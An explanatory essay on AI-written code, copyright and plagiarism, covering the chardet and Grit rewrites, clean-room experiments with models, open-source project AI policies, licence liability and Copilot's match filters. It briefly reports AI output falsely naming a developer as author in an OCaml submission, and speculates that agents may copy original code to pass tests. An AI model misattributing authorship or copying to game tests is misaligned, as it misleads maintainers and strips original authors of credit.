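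Many critics objected most to Blanchard keeping the program's name. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argues that independent code should have its own identity, even if that makes switching harder for users. Blanchard kept the name so that everyone would get the faster version automatically. Meeker considers the name a trademark issue, not a copyright one, and suggests that Blanchard may effectively control it after maintaining the program for so many years. Still, it was awkward to call the code independent while releasing it as the next version of the program it replaced.

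### Git rewritten in Rust

Scott Chacon's *Grit*, published in June 2026, describes a more ambitious rewrite. Chacon, a co-founder of GitHub, used AI agents to rebuild Git in the programming language Rust. Git is the GPL-licensed program that most programmers use to track changes to their code. The new version passed 41,715 of the 42,001 tests he used from Git's own collection, and cost him roughly $10,000 to $15,000. He released it under the MIT licence because he thought the large changes in its architecture meant it wasn't a derivative work.

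Chacon has a weaker case than Blanchard. According to a project description in Ruby Toolbox's *schacon grit*, the agents received a snapshot of Git's source code. His announcement also doesn't compare the two programs' code. Changing the language and architecture may have removed most of Git's expression, but agents with access to the original may translate it function by function wherever that is the easiest way to pass a test.

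*Grit*, a later description by Chacon's company, GitButler, lists `grit-git`, the part that imitates Git's commands, as now under GPL version 2 and the rest as still under MIT. This split protects users only if the MIT-licensed library contains no expression from Git. If it does, the GPL still applies to it.

Rewrites like these worry people who rely on copyleft, because a company can now do in days what used to take teams of engineers months. Meeker is less worried, because whoever rewrites a program to escape its licence must also maintain the new version, which almost always costs more than complying. Maintenance costs are a good reason not to rewrite Git, but they wouldn't deter anyone from rewriting a small library that rarely changes.

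Some projects have already reacted. In November 2026, Asahi Linux, which adapts Linux to Apple's Mac computers, began moving its own code from MIT to the GPL. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) says the project had spotted people using language models to get around its licence, and Linuxiac's *Asahi Linux Moves from MIT to GPL Licensing, Expands M3 Support* (2026) mentions concerns about commercial reuse. The GPL is stricter than MIT about copies and adaptations, but it can't stop a rewrite that contains none of the project's expression.

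### A clean room made of language models

A clean-room rewrite can be split between two AI sessions, one that reads the original and writes a specification, and another that writes the new program from it. Meeker sees some value in putting an AI between the people who know the old code and the new program. But for the two sessions to be truly separate, the second needs a model that was not trained on the original. A model that was trained on it has already been exposed to the code, even if the session is given only the specification.

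Hanmongkolchai (2025) tried something similar in *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique*, whose title uses another name for the clean-room method. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model whose training data is secret, read a piece of code and a requested change, then added comments explaining how to make the change. A weaker model then edited the code by following the comments. One of the weaker models, Comma, was trained only on openly licensed and public-domain text, which should exclude copyleft code.

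The test used 105 Python editing problems, with 20 attempts at each. These are the shares of attempts that passed every test when the models had detailed instructions:

| Editing model | Alone | With Gemini's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Comma | 9% | 21% |
| StarCoder2 | 35% | 42% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 69% |

Gemini alone scored 58%, so Phi-4 with Gemini's help did better than either model alone. But Phi-4's training data is mostly undisclosed, so it is a poor choice for a clean room. Comma has the best-documented training data of the three, but it failed almost four times out of five on small edits and was far from able to rewrite a library.

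The experiment also doesn't establish that the results are legally distinct from existing code, as Hanmongkolchai acknowledges. The editing model was given the code it was changing, whereas the second team in a clean room never sees that code. The experiment aimed to keep out anything Gemini had memorised, but detailed enough comments could pass that on too. Comma's training data may also include copyleft code that someone had reposted under the wrong licence.

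A model like Comma might be more useful as a comparison, which is how NEC used its second engineer. If a model that has never seen the original writes the same passage from a specification, the match probably comes from the task rather than from copying. The model would only have to write the disputed passage, not the whole program.

### Whether anyone can license AI-written code

Even if a rewrite contains nothing from the old program, its publisher may not hold copyright in it. In the United States only a human can be an author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The Copyright Office concluded the same year that prompts alone generally don't give users enough control to count as authors of the output. People can still hold copyright in what they add, such as code they write themselves or a creative arrangement of the model's output.

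Blanchard said he hadn't written chardet 7 by hand but had been closely involved in designing, reviewing and revising it. One version of the changelog from chardet (2026) credits changes to "Dan Blanchard via Claude". It is hard to say how much of the program this involvement entitles him to own.

If nobody owns the code, nobody needs a licence to use it, so its publisher can't use copyright to enforce the MIT licence's requirement to keep the notice. Blanchard says that switching to 0BSD avoids this problem, because that licence doesn't require users to keep the notice. The risk is greater for projects that release AI-written code under the GPL, since they might be unable to stop a company from using it in a closed product.

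These doubts don't help someone who has published a renamed copy. If the AI version of Function A contains protected expression, that expression still belongs to Function A's author, even if nobody owns the rest.

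## Judging whether it is plagiarism

Copyright doesn't cover ideas, but a person can plagiarise one. Suppose a lecturer gives students a list that should contain every whole number from 1 to n, with one missing, and tells them to work out a way to find it without help. One student writes this invented solution:

```python
def missing(nums):
    n = len(nums) + 1
    return n * (n + 1) // 2 - sum(nums)
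```

A second student reads it and hands in this:

```python
def find_gap(values):
    total = 0
    for k in range(1, len(values) + 2):
        total = total + k
    for v in values:
        total = total - v
    return total
```

Both functions subtract the actual sum of the list from the sum the complete list would have. The code is so different that JPlag would probably find no match. But the exercise was to find a method, and the second student took it from the first, so handing it in without saying so is plagiarism.

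Even if the first student had offered the solution freely, the second would still have misled the lecturer about who did the work. The same applies to open-source code. A student who submits part of chardet as coursework commits plagiarism even though they comply with its 0BSD licence.

Infringement and plagiarism can therefore occur together, separately or not at all. The table covers cases where the library and the leaked code contain protected expression.

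| | Plagiarism | No plagiarism |
|---|---|---|
| **Infringement** | A developer renames the variables in an MIT-licensed library and publishes it as her own, without the notices | Someone posts a company's leaked source code online with every author's name intact |
| **No infringement** | A student submits `find_gap` as an original method | A programmer uses `binary_search` at work without naming a source |

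The AI version of Function A could belong in any of the four cells. Which one depends on whether thirteen lines contain enough protected expression, what the stranger says about where they came from, and whose rules apply to him.

### University courses

Teachers dealt with renamed copies long before language models existed. In 1987, the computer scientists Faidhi and Robinson ranked the ways students disguise copied programs, from no changes up to changes in the program's logic. They put renaming identifiers near the bottom, just above changing the comments. Many programming courses now warn students that renaming the variables in someone else's program doesn't make it their own.

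In a survey, Georgina Cosma and Mike Joy asked 59 British academics who taught programming what they counted as plagiarism. Under the definition they published in 2008, a student plagiarises by reusing someone else's code and, "intentionally or unintentionally", failing to acknowledge it adequately, even if the original author agreed to the reuse.

Rules on AI vary much more. In 2023, Sam Lau and Philip Guo interviewed 20 instructors of introductory programming in nine countries. Many wanted to discourage AI-assisted cheating right away, but the instructors disagreed about whether to keep AI out of their courses in the long run or teach students to use it. In the American high-school course AP Computer Science Principles, students may use generative AI but must acknowledge any code it writes, as they would a person's. Failing to do so is plagiarism, and the student gets zero for the whole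 programming task.

A student who openly credits an AI assistant in a course that forbids AI altogether has still broken the rules. But "plagiarism" is the wrong word, because the student hasn't lied to anyone.

It often doesn't matter to a teacher whether a model memorised Function A or wrote something new, because the student didn't write the code in either case. Function B is therefore as serious as Function A, though harder to prove from a similarity score.

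### Scholarly publishing

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes many of the main computer science journals and conference papers, counts near-verbatim copying as plagiarism. A copied function with renamed identifiers fits that description.

ACM also holds authors responsible for what their tools produce, so an author can't answer a complaint by saying that the model did the copying. *ACM Publications Policy*, from ACM's human-computer interaction group, SIGCHI, explains that this responsibility includes plagiarism by AI tools and that authors could face penalties such as a publication ban.

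Authors have a separate duty to disclose some uses of AI. ACM's *Frequently Asked Questions* used to require disclosure whenever a tool generated new text, images, tables or code. ACM no longer requires authors to disclose AI help with writing, according to SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, which covers a 2027 conference on teaching computer science. But they must describe in the methods section how they used AI to create any code directly relevant to their conclusions. If a study of commuting times relied on the AI version of Function A to read its data, the authors would have to mention the assistant. They presumably wouldn't have to if they used the function only to time rehearsals for their conference talk.

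Authors who write "an AI assistant produced the duration parser" have fully met the disclosure rule, but they are still responsible for plagiarism if the parser turns out to be a copy.

SIGCSE's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, an earlier version of the same conference's rules, goes further. It warns that a model's output may count as a derivative work of its training material, and it requires authors who feed copyrighted works into a model to get explicit permission. The ruling in *Tremblay* suggests this is too broad as a statement of copyright law, but a conference can set a stricter rule for its own authors.

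Other publishers' rules may differ. *Generative AI Policies under the Microscope* (2024) found that many computer science conferences had no policy on generative AI, and that the rest varied in leniency, disclosure and sanctions. Some policies covered code as well as text. Many have probably changed since.

It is hard to say how often anyone enforces such rules for copied code. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* reports 82 new complaints in fiscal year 2025, 62 of them about authorship violations, including plagiarism. The figures don't separate copied programs from copied text.

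### Credit among working programmers

Outside the classroom, reuse is normal, and employers usually encourage it because rewriting standard code such as a binary search wastes money. The credit a programmer's colleagues expect depends on what she reuses. If she uses a whole library, she lists it among the program's dependencies and keeps its licence file. If she copies a function from another project, she should keep the author's notice and add a comment with a link to the project. For a standard technique, she doesn't need to credit anyone.

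Programmers often fail to credit code they copy. Sebastian Baltes and Stephan Diehl studied Java code copied from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site whose licence requires attribution. They estimated in 2019 that at most a quarter of the copied snippets had the required credit. Almost half of the programmers they surveyed admitted to copying from the site without attribution, and about two-thirds didn't know about the licence and its implications. Since many didn't know they owed credit, these findings don't show that programmers think uncredited copying is fine, but they do suggest that an employer would be unwise to treat one uncredited snippet as proof of dishonesty.

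Some projects have written rules for crediting other people's work. QEMU's *Code provenance* sets them for contributors to the emulator. Anyone who takes over an abandoned patch (a submitted change to the code) should keep the original author's name on it, say where they found it, and note who did which part. Even a reviewer who only suggests a non-trivial improvement should get a "Suggested-by" line.

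A contributor who took an abandoned patch, renamed its variables and submitted it under only their own name would break QEMU's rules on credit, even though the licence would let them reuse the code. This resembles submitting a renamed copy produced by an AI assistant, except that here the contributor knows whose work it is.

### The certificate that contributors sign

Linux, QEMU and many other projects require contributors to agree to the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). Linux introduced it in 2004, when a company called SCO was claiming that others had put its code into Linux. Contributors accept it by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to each patch. In doing so, they certify one of three things:

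- They created the contribution, in whole or in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence.
- It is based on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, is under a suitable open-source licence, and that licence lets them submit it.
- They received it from someone else who certified it, and haven't changed it.

They also accept that the project will keep a permanent public record of the contribution.

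Suppose Function A is under the GPL, and the stranger contributes the AI version to a project under the MIT licence. He would probably rely on the first option, because he wrote the prompt and perhaps tidied up the result. But if the code contains protected expression from Function A, he has no right to submit it under MIT. His statement is then false even if he believed it, because the first option makes no exception for what he doesn't know.

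The other two options fit even less well. The second includes the words "to the best of my knowledge", but he doesn't know what earlier work the code is based on, let alone its licence. The third requires another person who can certify the code, and a model isn't a person. QEMU gave much the same reason for banning AI-generated code, saying it was unclear how anyone could meet the second or third option with a model's output.

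Because the certificate concerns permission rather than credit, a contributor can sign it truthfully without naming the author of the earlier work. A valid sign-off is therefore no defence to a charge of plagiarism.

Contributors may know little about the AI-generated code they submit. In November 2025, one contributor submitted more than 13,000 lines of it to the OCaml programming language project to support debugging. Some of the files gave the author as Mark Shinwell, a developer who had worked on similar features for another version of OCaml. When a maintainer asked why, the contributor replied that "AI decided to do so and I didn't question it". The maintainers closed the proposal, partly because it was too large to review.

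The name didn't prove that the model had copied Shinwell's code, because models also make up names. But it was a clue that many users of AI assistants don't get, and it gave the contributor an obvious person to contact before submitting anything.

### How open-source projects handle AI contributions

Some projects began with bans. NetBSD, an operating system, already expected its developers to check that anyone whose code they imported hadn't copied it. NetBSD's *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024) records that in May 2024 the project also began presuming code from a language model to be "tainted" and requiring developers to get written approval from its core group before adding any. Tom's Hardware's *Linux distros ban 'tainted' AI-generated code* reported that Gentoo, a version of Linux, had introduced restrictions too.

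NetBSD's presumption avoids the difficulty of telling Function A from Function B, but it also excludes a lot of code that nobody copied.

QEMU's ban was stricter still, because it let maintainers reject a patch if they merely suspected AI use. In May 2026, Bonzini (2026, *docs/devel*) proposed relaxing it. He noted that projects accepting AI-assisted code had not yet had serious legal trouble, but he considered accidental copying an unsolved problem and doubted that careful reading would catch it. He therefore wanted to allow AI only where a copy would be easy to remove: tests, documentation, mechanical changes, and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Function A is short enough to be accepted as a bug fix under this proposal.

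Peter Maydell objected to letting maintainers make exceptions under the proposal. He argued that any limit on the damage from a copied contribution should apply to the whole project and not depend on one maintainer's opinion. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might be able to judge that some code was too specific to QEMU for the model to have copied it by accident. This seems right for code that connects two parts of QEMU, but much less so for a general tool such as a duration parser.

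According to OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026), QEMU changed its rules in December 2026 to accept some AI-generated code if contributors label it "AI-used-for" and take responsibility for it. The project has postponed a decision on large changes. Contributors must also write their own messages to the maintainers.

Linux accepts AI-assisted code more freely. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding a sign-off, because only a human can certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). Whoever submits the patch must review the code and make sure it complies with the licence.

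Linux also introduced an "Assisted-by" tag in 2026 to identify patches written with AI, but it didn't work well. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of 18,533 changes in one version of Linux carried the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors had never heard of the requirement, and others ignored it. At least one maintainer was deleting the tags, according to a discussion of *coding-assistants* (Brauner, 2026), a proposal to stop naming the model in them.

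Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that the maintainers agreed at a meeting in Prague on 8 October 2026 to drop the tag. The change is smaller than that title suggests, because maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, according to a passage quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). They want this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces the patch, rather than in the permanent history of the code. A missing tag is already very weak evidence that AI wasn't used, and anyone investigating a suspicious function in Linux years later may have to search old emails to find out whether AI wrote it.

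Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thinks that developers should understand their code and that it doesn't matter which tools they use. However, the Russian news item *В drivers/staging ядра Linux перестанут принимать созданные LLM патчи* (2026) reports that in August the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman began rejecting AI-generated patches to Linux's "staging" drivers, except for fixes to confirmed security flaws. Beginners learn to work on Linux by making simple repairs there, and they don't get that practice if AI generates the repairs. He warned that maintainers may see hiding a patch's origin as an attempt to deceive them. These rules are more like a university course's than a typical software project's.

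Many project rules on LLM use aren't mainly about copying. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, gives three reasons for the policy of the Rust programming language's main code repository: polished work no longer shows that its author made an effort or understood it, reviewers are short of time, and people waste that time by pasting text to and from a model. A contributor who breaks such a rule may be inconsiderate or dishonest without having plagiarised anyone.

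Projects haven't all moved in the same direction on AI-generated code. Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026) reports that Libreboot, which makes free start-up software for computers, dropped its total ban in November 2026. That autumn, nyalldawson's *Add QEP428* proposed a strict ban for the mapping program QGIS.

### The user who didn't know

Suppose the stranger typed one sentence, got the AI version of Function A, and published it under his own name without having heard of the original. He can still be liable for copyright infringement. Whether he plagiarized depends on his community's rules.

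Some rules treat plagiarism as a form of deceit. The American rules on misconduct in federally funded research cover only intentional, knowing or reckless plagiarism, not honest mistakes. The stranger would have a good defence under a rule like this, because he couldn't have concealed a source he had never heard of. But he knew he hadn't written the function himself. If he told an employer that he had, he lied about his own work, even if he didn't mean to take credit from anyone in particular.

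One objection to a rule based on intent is that it rewards users for not reading the assistant's output, because they then never discover that it came from someone else. An alternative is to treat carelessness as enough for plagiarism, which means deciding what a careful user would have done.

A careful user would have done a lot to check where Function A came from. The quirks that help a court infer copying should also make a user suspicious, and searching for the odd number might lead straight to the original. OpenInfra's *ai policy*, which applies to a group of cloud-computing projects, warns contributors that AI output may come from material with unclear or incompatible licences, so they can't easily claim they never considered the possibility. Function B contains nothing odd that would prompt a user to check.

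ACM's rule is stricter than a negligence rule if it applies even when careful authors couldn't have found the source. Cosma and Joy's definition also covers students who unintentionally fail to acknowledge code. The argument for being this strict is that the author chose to use the tool, benefits from the result, and is the only one who can correct the record. But it seems unfair to ban someone from publishing over a source they had no reasonable way to find. A better rule would require authors to correct the credit regardless of fault, but penalize only those who knew about the source or were careless.

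Other rules only require people to disclose that they used AI. They are easy to follow, and nobody has to investigate what the user knew. The table compares the three approaches for Function A:

| What the user did | Intent required | Carelessness is enough | Only AI disclosure required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had an assistant rename Function A, then labelled the result "written with AI" | Plagiarism | Plagiarism | No violation |
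| Published the output unread, without a label | Probably not plagiarism | Plagiarism | Violation |
| Published the output unread, with a label | Probably not plagiarism | Plagiarism | No violation |
| Read the output, searched for the odd number, found nothing, and added a label | Not plagiarism | Not plagiarism | No violation |

Disclosure can't be the only requirement. In the first row, the label is true, but the user copied Function A on purpose and hid its author.

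The three approaches matter less once Function A's author shows the stranger the original, because the stranger then knows where the code probably came from. If he adds the author's name, most communities would presumably treat the matter as an honest mistake. If he keeps presenting the function as his own, he can no longer claim that he didn't know.

### Whether "written with AI" gives credit

A label such as "written with AI" corrects the false impression that the user wrote the code, but it doesn't help a reader find Function A's author, check for later bug fixes or see the licence. The label may even make matters worse by suggesting that the code originated with the model.

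Projects seem to distinguish disclosure from credit. A message quoted in the Linux kernel mailing list's *coding-assistants* describes the policy of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many computers. Contributors must disclose AI use, but they may not list the AI as a co-author or add an "assisted-by" line. QEMU's "AI-used-for" label helps reviewers see which parts of a patch to examine more closely, and is not meant as credit. Neither the disclosure nor the label would satisfy a licence that requires the original author's notice.

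The user often can't name the author, because widely copied code is hard to trace and assistants are unreliable about their sources. Guessing would be worse than leaving the name out, because it could deprive the real author of credit and make someone else look responsible for the code's faults. The user can honestly say that an assistant produced the code and that a search found no source. If the rules require a known origin, the remaining option is to write the function from scratch, which shouldn't take long for thirteen lines.

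## Handling a match: licence duties, liability and checking tools

Anyone who suspects that an assistant has given them somebody else's code should look for the original before publishing. Adding a notice or writing a different function takes little work at that stage, but after a release the copy may be on thousands of computers and inside other people's programs.

Checking every loop would take longer than writing the code by hand. A search makes sense when code has unexplained details, like Function A's cap and pointless conversion, when comments or error messages don't fit the project, or when the assistant has flagged the code as matching public code.

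### Finding the source

1. Save the prompt, the output and the session log.
2. Look in the log for files the assistant opened and web pages it fetched.
3. Search the web and code-hosting sites for details that renaming leaves alone, such as `90061` or an unusual error message.
4. For larger amounts of code, run a scanner.
5. Compare each candidate with the output statement by statement, ignoring the names.

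Companies often buy commercial scanners for the fourth step. According to Li and colleagues, these tools pick out components and snippets that may come from third parties, then look up features such as names, version numbers and hashes in a database. Changing one character in a file changes its hash, so a scanner that relies on file hashes will miss a copy with renamed identifiers. A buyer should ask whether the scanner also removes identifiers and compares the remaining code.

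A search that finds nothing doesn't prove the code is new, because the original may be in a private or deleted repository. A dated note of what the user searched for is still useful evidence of care.

### Telling the original from a repost

Suppose the search finds Function A in two repositories, one under the GPL and one under MIT. The MIT version is more convenient, but if the owner of that repository copied the function from the GPL project, he had no right to offer it under MIT, and his licence gives nobody else permission to use it.

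A programmer can easily copy code without its licence text. Many projects keep that text in a separate file, so copying one source file leaves it behind. Copying a single function also leaves behind any licence notice at the top of the file.

*Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) looked for identical files across almost all public open-source projects. It found about 1.8 billion pairs of projects with different owners in which one project contained a file that had appeared earlier in the other. In 39.4% of the pairs, the combination of licences created a risk of noncompliance, often because a licence was missing or unclear. These are not proven violations, because the study compared the projects' current licences and some copiers may have had permission.

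Most of this copying is hard to see from a project's list of dependencies, the outside packages it declares. In a sample of high-risk pairs that shared at least ten files, checking dependencies would have revealed only 2.43% of the reuse. Jahanshahi and colleagues also cite a study that found people changing a file's licence after copying it. Their method detects only unchanged files, so it can't measure how often renamed functions lose their licences.

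They treated the project with the earliest commit, or saved change, as the creator of each file. This is a sensible start, but commit dates can be wrong or faked, and an old project may have moved to GitHub long after it began. Release dates in a package registry and archived web pages can help check the dates. The best evidence is a history that shows someone writing the function over several commits. If the function appears complete in a project's first commit, its author may have copied it from elsewhere.

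The user then has to find the licence that applies to that code. Jahanshahi and colleagues cite another study in which the main licence didn't fully reflect the licences inside about half of the GitHub projects examined. The user should therefore also check the file's header, its folder and the version, because a licence can change between releases. Chardet 6.0.0, for example, is under the LGPL, while the 7.x releases are now under 0BSD. If the code has no licence, the author has kept all rights.

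### Choosing what to do

| Choice | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it as it is | The code is standard, like Function B | The user may be wrong about that |
| Keep it and credit the author | The licence is MIT, Apache or similar | The notices have to stay with every later copy |
| Keep it and follow the copyleft terms | The project already uses a compatible licence | A closed product may have to publish its source |
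| Ask the author for permission | The code is valuable and has few owners | The author may refuse or not answer |
| Replace it | The code is short, or its licence is unclear or unsuitable | The new version needs testing |
| Remove it | The program doesn't need it | The program loses a feature |

Under MIT, credit is nearly always the easiest choice. If Function A came from an MIT-licensed library, the stranger could put a comment like this above his version (the names are invented):

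```python
# Adapted from parse_duration in the "durations" library
# Copyright (c) 2021 Jane Author
# MIT License: full text in licenses/durations.txt
# Changes: identifiers renamed
```

The full licence text has to be in the file that the attribution comment names. If the person writing the comment isn't sure that the AI assistant took the function from the library, they can write "matches" instead of "adapted from".

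For copyleft code, the licence of the user's own project matters most. A project under GPL version 3 can include a GPL version 3 function if it keeps the notices. A company with a closed product will usually prefer to replace thirteen lines rather than argue about whether their licence extends to the whole program. Even two open-source licences can be incompatible. The Free Software Foundation considers Apache 2.0 compatible with version 3 of the GPL but not version 2.

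Replacement code should be written from a description of the task, ideally by a colleague who hasn't seen the match. The independent version of Function A, with its table of units, shows how different the result can be. Asking the assistant to "make it look different" is a bad idea because the new version may keep most of the original, and the request will be in the log as evidence that the user knew about the source and tried to hide it.

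Deleting the function from the current version leaves it in old releases and in the repository's history, where anyone can still download it. If the function is under the MIT licence, a corrected release is probably enough in practice. If it is a company's leaked code, the user may also have to withdraw the old releases and remove the function from the history.

### Private use and distribution

Many licence duties begin only when someone passes the code on. GPL version 3 lets people run and modify a program privately without publishing their changes, and the Apache 2.0 duties likewise begin with distribution. MIT requires its copyright and licence notice in all copies, which in theory includes a script on one laptop, although the original code's author is unlikely to find out.

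A company distributes code when it sells a program, publishes a repository, releases a phone app or sends a finished program to a client. A website also distributes the JavaScript that visitors' browsers download, so putting the JavaScript version of Function A on a web page counts as distribution. Running the Python version on the company's own server normally doesn't count under the ordinary GPL. The Affero GPL, a stricter variant, requires anyone who runs a modified version as an online service to offer the source to the service's users.

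If the author gave no licence, though, even internal use needs permission or a defence such as fair use. Internal scripts often end up in products, so it is worth recording where the code came from straight away.

### What happens when someone ignores the licence

The Federal Circuit's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) is the leading American ruling on liability for breaching an open-source licence. Robert Jacobsen managed a project that gave away DecoderPro, a program for configuring the chips in model trains, under the open-source Artistic License. Matthew Katzer and his company sold a competing program that contained parts of DecoderPro. They left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and the reference to the licence, and didn't identify the source or describe their changes. They also renamed some of the files without referring to the originals.

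Katzer admitted the copying but said he had a licence. He argued that the licence terms he had ignored were only promises, so Jacobsen could sue for breach of contract but not for copyright infringement. The trial judge agreed and refused a preliminary injunction. That ruling would have left people who give their software away, as Jacobsen did, with little protection, because contract damages usually compensate for lost money.

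The Federal Circuit disagreed. It distinguished covenants, which are promises, from conditions, which limit the permission to copy. Breaking a covenant is a breach of contract, but someone who copies without meeting a condition may have no permission to do so and can be liable for infringement. The Artistic License called its terms conditions and allowed copying "provided that" the user met them. Under California law, "provided that" normally creates a condition.

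The court also rejected the argument that Jacobsen had no economic interest in code he gave away. Attribution leads later users back to the project, where they may help to improve it.

Jacobsen won the appeal, but when the case went back to the trial judge, the judge again refused a preliminary injunction because Jacobsen hadn't presented enough evidence of harm. The parties settled in early 2010.

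The ruling's reasoning fits MIT, Apache 2.0 and the GPL well, because all three describe their main requirements for distribution as conditions. A company that ships a protected function without the required notices therefore risks an infringement claim, even under a licence as permissive as MIT. Unlike Katzer, who hadn't disputed Jacobsen's copyright, the stranger can still argue that Function A contains nothing protected and that he didn't need a licence.

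An author who registered the work in time can ask a US court for statutory damages, which don't require proof of a financial loss. These normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work, and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Wilfulness is much easier to prove if a user keeps shipping the code after learning where it came from.

Violating GPL version 3 ends the violator's rights under the licence, but a first-time violator regains them permanently by fixing the violation within 30 days of the copyright holder's notice. Version 2 has no such grace period. Under either version, a company can usually stop distributing the GPL code instead of publishing its own source code, which a judge would not automatically order it to do. It may still owe damages for earlier copies. Jahanshahi and colleagues note that lawsuits over BusyBox, a GPL-licensed set of system tools, often ended in settlements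 in which companies agreed to release source code.

A contract claim is harder to bring against someone who got the code from an assistant and never saw the licence, because it is difficult to argue that they agreed to its terms. They can still infringe copyright, since infringement doesn't require agreement. The contract claims in *Doe v. GitHub* are against the companies behind GitHub Copilot, and no court has reached a final decision on them.

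### Who is liable

The person who publishes the code is the most obvious defendant, because he distributed it and can be liable even if he didn't know it was a copy. If he published it as part of his job, his employer is generally liable too. The employer often sells the program and usually has more money to pay damages. If a freelancer promised a client that the work infringes nobody's rights, the client can try to recover its losses from him.

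The assistant's supplier is harder to hold responsible for what its users publish, especially since *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices about illegal file sharing on its network, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Cox wasn't contributorily liable for its subscribers' infringement.

Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, explains that the majority limited contributory liability to providers that encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Knowing that some customers would infringe isn't enough. Two justices agreed with the result but would have kept other grounds, such as intentionally aiding an infringement.

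Coding assistants have lawful uses. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) concludes that a tool's developer shouldn't be contributorily liable just because some users generate infringing output, as long as it doesn't market, design or steer the tool towards infringement. So Function A's author probably couldn't make a vendor liable for its users' copies merely by sending it a complaint. He'd have a better case against a vendor that advertised its assistant as a way to strip the GPL from popular libraries.

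*Cox* has already affected AI lawsuits. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reports that the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* agreed to drop their claim that OpenAI had materially contributed to users' infringement. In August, Judge Stein also refused to let them add new contributory infringement theories against Microsoft because they hadn't shown good cause for changing their complaints. His ruling therefore doesn't establish that such theories would always fail.

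*Cox* gives vendors less help against a claim of direct infringement, because an assistant's model produces the code, while an internet provider carries files that its subscribers choose. The copyright holder could argue that the vendor itself made the copy, though courts haven't settled that question.

The Supreme Court also did not change vicarious liability, which applies to a company that can supervise an infringement and benefits from it financially. Ochoa expects copyright owners to rely on it more after *Cox*. An appeals court had already rejected this claim against Cox because subscribers paid the same flat fee whether or not they infringed. Evidence that frequent infringers paid more for extra data did not persuade the court. Vendors that charge a subscription for a coding assistant could make a similar argument.

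None of this protects the user. If the vendor isn't liable, the original author has more reason to pursue whoever published the generated code.

### What vendor indemnities cover

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal losses. Vendors mostly offer them to business customers. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers sued over the output of its Copilot products, and to pay any judgment or settlement, if they had used the built-in guardrails and filters. OpenAI announced a similar promise to business customers that November. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, listed "IP indemnity" among the features of Copilot Business in early 2024.

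The exclusions matter a great deal for near-copies. OpenAI's early terms, for example, excluded customers who:

- knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe
- had turned off or ignored filtering or citation features
- had modified the output or combined it with other companies' products.

Taken literally, the last exclusion could cover much ordinary programming, since developers nearly always edit generated code and combine it with something else. The first exclusion would probably apply to the stranger once he found Function A's repository and shipped the code anyway.

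GitHub's 2023 terms for Copilot made its indemnity depend on setting the public-code filter to "Block", but GitHub announced in February 2026 that its Copilot coding agent doesn't support this mode. A company that relies on the indemnity should ask the vendor in writing whether it covers agents, and check the exclusions in its current contract, because vendors revise these terms often.

An indemnity also can't give the customer permission to use the code. If a court orders the customer to stop selling a product that contains a copy, the customer still has to replace the code, even if the vendor pays the legal fees.

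### What Copilot's filter and references catch

Copilot can either block suggestions that match public code or show them with references to the matching repositories. The user usually has to choose, because references appear only if the settings allow matching suggestions or the product has no Block mode, according to GitHub's *Find matching code*. Blocking is simpler, but a reference gives the user a chance to keep useful code and comply with its licence.

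According to GitHub's *Code referencing*, Copilot compares a suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, with an index of every public repository on GitHub.com. The index leaves out private repositories and code on other sites. Matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. GitHub says that when Copilot finds a match, it notifies the user of the matching repositories and any detected licences.

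These features work differently in different parts of Copilot:

| Where the code appears | What Copilot checks or shows |
|---|---|
| Inline suggestions in the editor | References only for suggestions the user accepts without altering them |
| Copilot Chat | A notice under the code, with a link to details of the match |
| Coding agent | A highlight in the session log, with a link to the original code |

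GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) says that the agent highlights matches in the log even if the company has chosen the Block setting. Unless someone reads the logs, the company may ship matching code that it believes the filter would have stopped.

A renamed copy will probably pass a filter that compares text. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes a filter for matches of at least 150 characters that ignores whitespace, but doesn't mention ignoring names. Function A has 263 characters without whitespace, so a word-for-word copy is long enough to match. The longest piece of text Function A shares with the AI version is `)returnmin(`, which has 11 characters. GitHub has said elsewhere that its filter also blocks near matches, but these may not include code in which every chosen name is different. Research on language models has found that filters for exact matches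 often miss copies with small changes.

So the lack of a reference is weak evidence that the code is original. A reference doesn't prove copying either, especially for standard code like Function B.

Amazon and Google have offered similar references in their coding assistants. The same questions apply to them: how long a match must be, which code is indexed, and whether renaming identifiers prevents the tool from finding a match.

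### CodeGenLink

*CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2025) describes a GitHub Copilot extension for Visual Studio Code that looks for the sources of code by searching the web instead of a fixed index. It can generate code and look for matches immediately, or check any code that the user selects.

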